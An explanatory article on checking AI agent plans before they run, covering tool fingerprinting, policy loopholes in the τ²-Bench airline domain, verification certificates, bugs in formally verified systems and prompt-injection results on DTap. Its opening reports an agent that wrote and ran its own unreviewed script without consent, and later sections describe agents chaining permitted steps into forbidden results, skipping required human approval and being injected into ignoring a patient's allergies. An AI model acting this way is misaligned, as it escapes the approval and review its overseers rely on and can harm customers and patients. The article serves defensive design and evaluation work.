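*No Attack Required* (2026) tested agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. One skill told the agent to run a security script immediately, without asking for consent, but the package didn't include the script. The agent wrote its own 6-kilobyte script and ran it without review. A checker that looked only at the script's name would have approved the step.

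Before a plan runs, the interpreter can compare each tool's digital fingerprint with the fingerprint of the version a reviewer approved, and stop if the tool is missing or different. This works for tools on the company's own machines. For an outside service, the company can run regular tests and compare the results with the tool's description. It can also check the bank statement after each payment, though this would detect an error only after it had occurred.

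### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The airline policy in τ²-Bench forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. It allows customers to upgrade such a ticket and allows flight changes in other cabins. An agent can therefore upgrade the ticket and then change the flights. It can also cancel the ticket and book another. The policy doesn't specify whether either sequence is acceptable.

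*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 17 gaps, ambiguities and contradictions in the airline and retail policies. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and three models handled these tasks differently. They affected none of the retail tasks, because the tools closed the gaps. For example, modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject any further changes.

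To prevent a forbidden combination, the checker needs a rule about the result and a record of earlier steps. It could refuse to change the flights on any ticket that was originally basic economy. But first somebody has to decide what the policy means, and the benchmark's next version has opposite answers for two tasks that depend on the same clause.

Plans by different agents can also be unsafe in combination, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that checking each agent separately cannot detect this. The agents need a shared record that the interpreter checks before each action.

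### Too much trust in the certificate

A reviewer who sees "verified" next to the invoice plan may assume that somebody has checked the account. Rules can also look better than they are. *No Attack Required* had a language model rate the safety rules in 120 skills whose rules agents had broken. The model rated every rule well-written in 46 of those skills. One rule required "explicit approval" in "critical domains" but defined neither term. Human reviewers might have noticed such problems, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

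A certificate should therefore list its assumptions and omissions along with its results:

```
Proved:       at most 3 tool calls, including 1 payment
Assumed:      every tool replies; pay sends only the stated amount
Not checked:  who owns the account; whether the goods arrived
```

The last line tells the reviewer what to look at before approving the plan.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

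Engineers have found similar gaps in software with much stronger proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
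| Unverified code that connects the system to networks and disks | 11 | A user could hide extra commands inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported success for any program |
| Specifications | 2 | A version without protection against duplicate requests still passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

The hidden commands worked because the server used line breaks to separate commands but let users include line breaks in their data. Another bug came from undocumented behaviour in a library function, which kept part of a failed message and could attach it to the next one.

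Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in the specification by changing seven lines of code to remove the protection against duplicates. The developers said their specification was never meant to cover duplicates. An invoice agent with the same gap in its specification could pay an invoice twice and still pass verification.

The proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. They also built tests for the code around the proofs, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests give the verifier a program that it should reject. An agent's developer could test the plan checker, the interpreter and its connections to tools in the same way.

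### Safety claims that the checks support

Checking a plan in advance still brings real gains. If the interpreter follows the plan and the tools match their descriptions, a company can make these claims:

| What the system guarantees | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A complete list of possible tool calls, none of which can delete files | The plan cannot delete files |
| At most one payment, with a maximum of $5,000 | A forged invoice can cost the company at most $5,000 |
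| Approval before `pay` on every path | The plan makes no payment without a recorded approval |
| A check of the whole plan before the first call | A plan that the checker rejects moves no money |

Checks of this kind find real faults. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the checker AgentProof examined 18 agent workflows and found that 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. It can check workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second.

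Limiting an agent's actions also makes attacks less effective. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents were allowed only to read data, so the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where few tasks require changing records, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and performance on ordinary tasks did not change.

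These claims cover an agent's actions but not what it tells people. With LeanGuard, attacks that work through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel tests, compared with 41.0% without it. Some medical attacks, such as getting the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, can succeed without any forbidden tool call.
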